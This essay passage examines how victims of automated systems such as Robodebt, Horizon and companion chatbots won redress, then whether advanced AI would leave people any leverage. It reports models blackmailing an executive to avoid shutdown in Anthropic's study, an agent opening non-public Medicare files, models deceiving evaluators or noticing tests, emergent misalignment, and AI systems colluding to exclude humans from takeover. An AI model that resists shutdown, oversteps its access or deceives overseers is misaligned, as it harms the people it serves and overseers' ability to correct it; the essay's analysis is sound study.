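Hardly anyone responsible has faced punishment. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it, arguing that another inquiry would add nothing (IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*). Hundreds of people complained to the inspector who oversees the commission, and she found that its head had not properly removed himself from the decision despite a conflict of interest (The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell at the first*). The commission then investigated.

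In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled another department while the scheme was on its way to the Cabinet, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made to investigators. Felicity de Somerville, from whose bank account the scheme had taken $11,500 without warning, called this "grossly disappointing" (Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026)).

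British police had interviewed 12 of their 15 current suspects by the end of November 2026 but had charged nobody, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. The police expect to finish preparing their files in late 2027 or early 2028. The inquiry's final report, which should deal with blame, had not appeared. Dutch prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal case against the tax authority.

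### Parents against chatbot companies

Parents who sued over AI chatbots got results much sooner. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

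OpenAI denies responsibility. In its reply that November, it argued that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Suicide usually has several causes, and what Adam would have done without ChatGPT is hard to establish.

Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead in May 2025, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. She also declined, at that stage, to rule that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. Such a ruling could have ended much of the case.

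On 16 September 2025, Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother who used the name Jane Doe testified to a Senate subcommittee. Garcia said that Character.AI had kept her from seeing her son's last messages by calling them trade secrets. Doe, whose son survived but needed residential care, said that the company had tried to force her into private arbitration. The company relied on terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that limited its liability to $100.

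OpenAI had promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and introduced them two weeks after the hearing. In October California passed a law on companion chatbots that Garcia had supported. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. It also lets people sue over violations. In November Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths.

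These families had several advantages over the victims of Robodebt and Horizon. They had a record of what the machine had produced. Adam's parents could read his conversations on his phone and quote them in court, while a subpostmaster had only her word against Horizon's figures. Nobody had accused their children of fraud. American lawyers will take such cases for a share of the damages, and a judge could order the companies to hand over internal documents. Senators of both parties wanted to be seen protecting children, and the companies needed parents to trust them.

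The changes were also fairly cheap. Character.AI said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users. On the day he signed the companion law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many chatbots away from children altogether, because he thought it might amount to a ban. The families had influence partly because the harm was so terrible and visible. A lonely adult who gradually stops seeing friends because he prefers a chatbot has no obvious date of injury, and may not think he has been harmed.

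### Files opened in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. If any of those files concerned a patient, she had no way of noticing, because the intrusion did not result in a bill or a letter to her and any record of it was in logs she could not read.

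Everything that eventually helped the subpostmasters depended on their knowing that something had happened to them. They could contact a journalist, find one another and hire a lawyer. People who do not know they have been harmed can do none of this, and neither can a proxy who has not heard of the harm. In the earlier model, the deciders cannot give any weight (w) to a harm that nobody has reported, and resistance (pC) is zero because nobody knows there is anything to resist. A government that waits for complaints would therefore count a system whose harms go unnoticed among its safest.

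The delay of about three months was much shorter than the four years that Robodebt's victims waited. But the Australian government learned of the incident only because OpenAI, the company responsible, found it in its logs and chose to report it.

### Duties to report

One remedy is to require companies to report incidents. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office within 15 days of discovering them. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and the risk of catastrophe, so opening files on a foreign health portal probably would not qualify. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them.

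Both deadlines start when the company learns of an incident. Such a rule could have shortened the delay between August and September in the Medicare incident, but not the two months before OpenAI noticed. A law would have to require companies to monitor their agents and keep logs that outsiders can inspect to shorten that earlier delay. It would also have to specify who tells the people affected, since a report to a regulator does not by itself reach patients.

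Existing reporting duties have had mixed results. American companies must report serious crashes of self-driving cars to the federal road safety regulator. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits that month after officials learned about it. Because the law required Cruise to report the crash, the omission was a crime, and in 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

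There is better statistical evidence on laws that require organisations to tell people when someone has stolen their data. American states adopted these laws at different times, which let Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compare them in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6 per cent. The reduction was modest, perhaps because people who receive a notice can watch their bank accounts but cannot get their data back.

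### Rights to an explanation

A right to an explanation would have done more for Robodebt's victims, whose debt notices did not show how the debt was calculated. The woman with the invented debt of $2,600 could have found the mistake in minutes if the department had told her in its letter that it had spread six months' pay over a year. With the same right, Dutch parents might have learned that they had lost everything over one missing document.

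European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of important decisions that a computer makes about them, but using that right can take years. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The company that ran the check resisted giving her a proper explanation, even after an Austrian court found that it had broken the law, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice. In February 2025 that court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the credit company had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

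Uber drivers did better with support from a drivers' union. Several had lost their accounts after the company's software flagged them for fraud, and in April 2023 they won a ruling from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that Uber had to explain its decisions. Uber did not fully comply, and that October a lower court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

These people at least knew that someone had turned them down or dismissed them, but job applicants often do not know that software has ranked them. New York City tried to address this with a law that took effect in 2023. It requires employers who use such software to have it audited for bias, publish the results and tell applicants that they use it. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their software is covered, so the others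 were not necessarily breaking it.

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and received two in two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller. City officials also reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

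## Whether advanced AI would leave the people it harms any leverage

Courts could fine employers in New York, and a television drama could alarm British ministers, because people still ran the organisations that used the software. Later AI systems may do most of the work people do now and make many of the decisions. Some researchers doubt that anything would correct the wrongs such systems caused. Their main argument resembles the contrast between the builder and the slaveholder.

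### Why a machine's values might go uncorrected

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can think as well as people about nearly anything, to be deadly. One of his reasons concerns training, in which developers have a model make predictions or attempt tasks and adjust it whenever it does badly. A model with false beliefs about the world does badly at many different tasks, so training keeps correcting those beliefs. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he writes. But a model may behave well in every test while pursuing something its developers never intended. It scores as high as a model with the right aims, so training does not correct its aims.

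His colleague Nate Soares makes the same point using the image of a valley that balls roll into from many starting places. Many kinds of training push a model towards accurate thinking, but "there's no analogously-strong attractor well pulling the AGI's objectives towards your preferred objectives". Both men compare training with evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but eventually produced people clever enough to invent contraception.

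Decades of technical progress likewise made Cuba's slaveholding planters much better at producing sugar without making them more moral. They put steam engines in their mills and opened a railway in 1837, eleven years before mainland Spain had one.

Critics of the argument reply that developers decide what counts as doing badly, so they can mark a model down for cruelty as easily as for bad arithmetic, and by the same method. This is a good reply, but a limited one, because developers can only mark what they notice. Yudkowsky adds that people make predictable mistakes when they judge a model's answers, and that a model can also earn high marks by deceiving them. A developer who infers good values from good behaviour is reasoning rather like the planter who inferred consent from obedience.

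Critics also point out that reality includes other people, who can make bad values hard to act on. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue ended slavery there by revolting, while no storm or crop failure would have taught the planters that they must not own human beings. People harmed by an AI system might likewise supply the correction that nature does not, provided they still had some leverage over the system or its owners.

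### Two accounts of how people could lose their leverage

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence without any machine seizing power. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, audiences, voters and soldiers. Each time a cheaper machine replaces a person, that dependence weakens, even if nobody intends it. One loss can also lead to another, since a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying against their protections. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, highlights the most extreme outcome they describe, in which people resemble "cattle in an industrial farm".

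Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by analogy with oil-rich countries. The "resource curse" is the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine think one cause is that rulers who live on oil money gain nothing from educating their people. AI that replaces labour would put every government and large company in that position. A note in an earlier essay that became part of the series, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, clarifies that its main concern is that society as a whole would have less reason to care about people, rather than the divide between rich and poor, as some readers had thought.

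### What people could still withhold

Strikes work because employers lose money when work stops. If a machine can do the job, employers can respond to a strike by installing it sooner. They can't yet do this in the trades where people have struck over AI. Hollywood writers won limits on its use in 2023 after nearly five months, and in 2025 video-game performers ended a strike of almost a year with a contract that requires their consent before a studio copies their voices or movements. Jedlička thinks that the skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may organise better than earlier workers did. But the writers and performers won because studios still needed them, and they used that power partly to prepare for a time when studios might not need them.

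Governments also need people to tax. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes judging whether that need is fading by where government revenue comes from. Company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The curse would have taken hold if other countries came to rely on AI companies for revenue as those two rely on oil. It has hardly begun in the United States, where taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls still raised more than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2025.

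Votes may be a more durable source of leverage. Retired people in rich democracies mostly neither work nor fight, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. This counts against the view that political power always follows economic usefulness, though workers may be more willing to support pensioners than the permanently unemployed, because they expect to grow old themselves. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, worries that elections, laws and the threat of strikes could all survive on paper while a small group with vast numbers of AI workers got round them, according to Qureshi's introduction to an interview with her. Black Southerners in 1900 likewise had a constitutional right to vote that was of very little use to them in most places.

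People have also had bargaining power because governments needed them as soldiers. *The Intelligence Curse* takes an ancient example from MacInnes and colleagues' *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and economic inequality fell once mass infantry replaced elite charioteers. France in 1793 and the Union in the American Civil War both offered slaves freedom when they needed soldiers. A government with enough autonomous weapons would not need to make such an offer. No government has reached that point. Drones do much of the killing in Ukraine, but both armies still struggled to find enough men in 2025.

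When a government needs neither people's work nor their taxes, their remaining leverage is revolt, and oil states show that it can be enough. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work *The Intelligence Curse* cites, argue that credible threats of revolt led rulers in most of the Gulf monarchies, Oman above all, to build welfare states. Oman's sultan spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion.

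Drago and Laine accept this history but doubt that it will repeat itself. A ruler who gives way under threat can return to repression when the threat fades, as Napoleon did in Guadeloupe. AI could also let a government spot nearly every plot in advance and defeat an uprising with cheap drones. One can add that past rebels often depended on soldiers who would not act against them, as when Brazil's officers asked in 1887 not to hunt fugitives. An operator could send drones after anyone without needing such soldiers to cooperate.

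Jedlička objects that accounts like Kulveit's describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. They include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline. He recalls the Swing riots and the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. He sees recent hunger strikes against AI development and attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data as precursors of something larger. He expects people who live off AI to form one bloc and people it has pushed aside to form an opposing one.

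That is a fair complaint about the scenarios, and it makes a quiet slide less likely. It shows that people will resist, but not that they will win. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites. As recently as 2025, young protesters in Nepal brought down the government within two days of the first police shootings and debated on Discord, a chat platform, who should lead the next government. But Nepal's government lacked the kind of surveillance that Drago and Laine have in mind.

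Leaving gives people leverage only if someone else wants their work. Runaway slaves weakened the Confederacy because Union camps put them to work, and programmers earn high salaries because rival companies compete for them. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and the board gave in within days. A company whose software wrote itself could let such employees leave. Customers can also boycott a product, but people without wages have little money to withhold.

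Publicity works by moving people who have some other kind of leverage, such as the television viewers whose votes British ministers feared losing, so it would weaken as those other kinds of leverage weakened. It could fail sooner if people get their news through AI assistants. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a hypothetical society in which most users prefer assistants that play down what is going wrong, and companies supply them because they sell. Victims could then speak freely but reach few people.

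### Whom the victims would be trying to move

The same essay argues that Kulveit and colleagues go too far. It accepts that most people could lose their wages and influence, but asks how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs. These few dozen people would own or control the machines, and could ask an honest AI adviser to warn them if they were heading for ruin. If AI does what its owners want, all the income that no longer goes to workers would presumably go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax it. The essay guesses that a world in which every human loses power despite reliable AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. A reader who commented on *Gradual Disempowerment* also found the argument about concentration of power sounder.

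The critics seem right about this, but most people would find it little comfort. A few human owners would at least be capable of pity and shame. Some would have relatives or friends among the people they had harmed, and such ties helped gay men and women change minds. But the owners would also be extremely prone to what Anderson calls moral bias, because nobody could hold them to account. In the first section's invented figures, testimony ended a practice only because resistance added a little to its effect, and here there would be no resistance. The owners might be so rich that kindness cost them almost nothing. Drago and Laine answer that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point, and the treatment of hens in the richest societies in history supports them.

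Testimony would be much less likely to sway an AI system acting on its own aims than a human audience. The system might understand Mary Prince's account better than any reader did in 1831 and still give it no weight, because a competent system would know what hurts people but need not care. It could even use testimony to keep people quiet. People could influence it only while it depended on them for something, such as electricity or repairs. Slaves had this kind of leverage because their owners lived off their work.

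### Time and survivors

Brazil abolished slavery with its Golden Law 101 years after the London abolition committee first met. Few of the people enslaved at the time of that meeting lived to see this, but there were always others who could run away, rebel or describe what had happened to them. Victims can help correct a moral wrong only if some of them survive. In his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky makes a similar point about training when he argues that developers cannot teach a dangerous system to be safe by letting it kill them and then correcting it.

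A wrong could also become permanent without killing anyone. As the world nears peak oil production, Saudi Arabia has begun to diversify its economy and its rulers have eased some restrictions on women. *The Intelligence Curse* points out that AI will not run out, so no similar pressure would build up later.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that a slow decline gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI, and suggests leaving much of the work until the problem is clearer. But the victims of Robodebt and Horizon, which were simpler software, waited years for an admission of fault, even in democracies with courts and a free press. Slow harm is easier to notice, but people may notice it only after they have lost the means to stop it. Jedlička's "social singularity" offers more hope. He means a sudden break in society that happens before very powerful AI arrives,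 because people expect it. If he is right, people may use their leverage while they still have it.

### Reasons to expect better

Slaveholders learned mostly from other slaveholders. AI models learn from an enormous body of human writing, including Douglass, Jacobs and the testimony of workers, patients and prisoners, so they start with evidence that slaveholders avoided, and they can use it. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah's newspaper column on ethics.

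The same body of writing includes Thornwell's sermons. Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because a model can learn to give them as it learns to answer anything else. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, supports his caution. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies a job at an invented firm, where an executive planned to shut the model down and his emails revealed an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of trials. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical before they attempted it, so models, like people, can evidently act against their stated moral views. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever behaved like this, but that it often remarked that it seemed to be in a test.

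Some researchers think, contrary to Yudkowsky and Soares, that learning human values is easier for an AI than gaining the skill to act on them. Beren Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, and that human writing is full of such judgements. A model should therefore learn human values early and apply them fairly well in new situations, and gain the skill to act on them later.

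In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without warning them. The model then gave disturbing answers to a set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. So a model's values do seem to spread from one area to others, as Millidge expects. Good conduct may spread this way, but in this experiment a small amount of bad training also had wide effects.

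Another hope is that several AI systems would keep one another in check. Drago and Laine expect many competing systems rather than one that rules the world. Rivalry has helped victims before, as when Spain and France bid against each other for the support of the rebels of Saint-Domingue. But they bid because both needed soldiers, and rival AI systems might need nothing that people could offer. Yudkowsky predicts that sufficiently advanced systems would make agreements with one another and leave humans out.

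Today's models may also be too alike to catch one another's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. This finding concerns errors rather than collusion, and a second model would still catch many mistakes. Competition would help victims more if the companies behind the systems still wanted the victims' custom or votes.

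AI could also strengthen victims. A claimant with a Robodebt letter and her payslips could now ask a chatbot to check the sum. In the United States, Counterforce Health offers patients a free AI tool that drafts appeals when insurers refuse to pay for treatment. Insurers also use software to handle claims, however, and it is too early to say who gains more. The same tools can also make testimony easier to fake. In 2025 Southern California's air-quality agency received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances, many of them through a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning, and its board voted the plan down. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that when agency staff contacted a few of the supposed writers, some said they had written nothing. Officials who cannot tell real complaints from invented ones may ignore both, which would most hurt people who have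 no other leverage.

The best reply is that people can secure laws and institutions before they lose the power to demand them. Norway found oil after more than sixty years as an independent democracy with honest officials and a critical press. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway differs from a country such as Congo in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions made the difference. That is a fair criticism of comparing two countries, but it is weaker against a study of many countries over time.

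Norwegians also kept most of their leverage. They went on working, paying taxes and serving in the army, so Norway does not show that institutions would survive if the economy no longer needed people. Martin's Act comes closer, since it has lasted without any pressure from the horses it protects, but it required little of anyone.

People have begun to demand such laws for AI, with some success. In July 2025 the United States Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Within two months, investors and technology executives had committed more than $100 million to a political group that would oppose candidates who favoured strict rules. That money may well defeat some of those candidates, but spending it on elections suggests that the donors still think votes matter.
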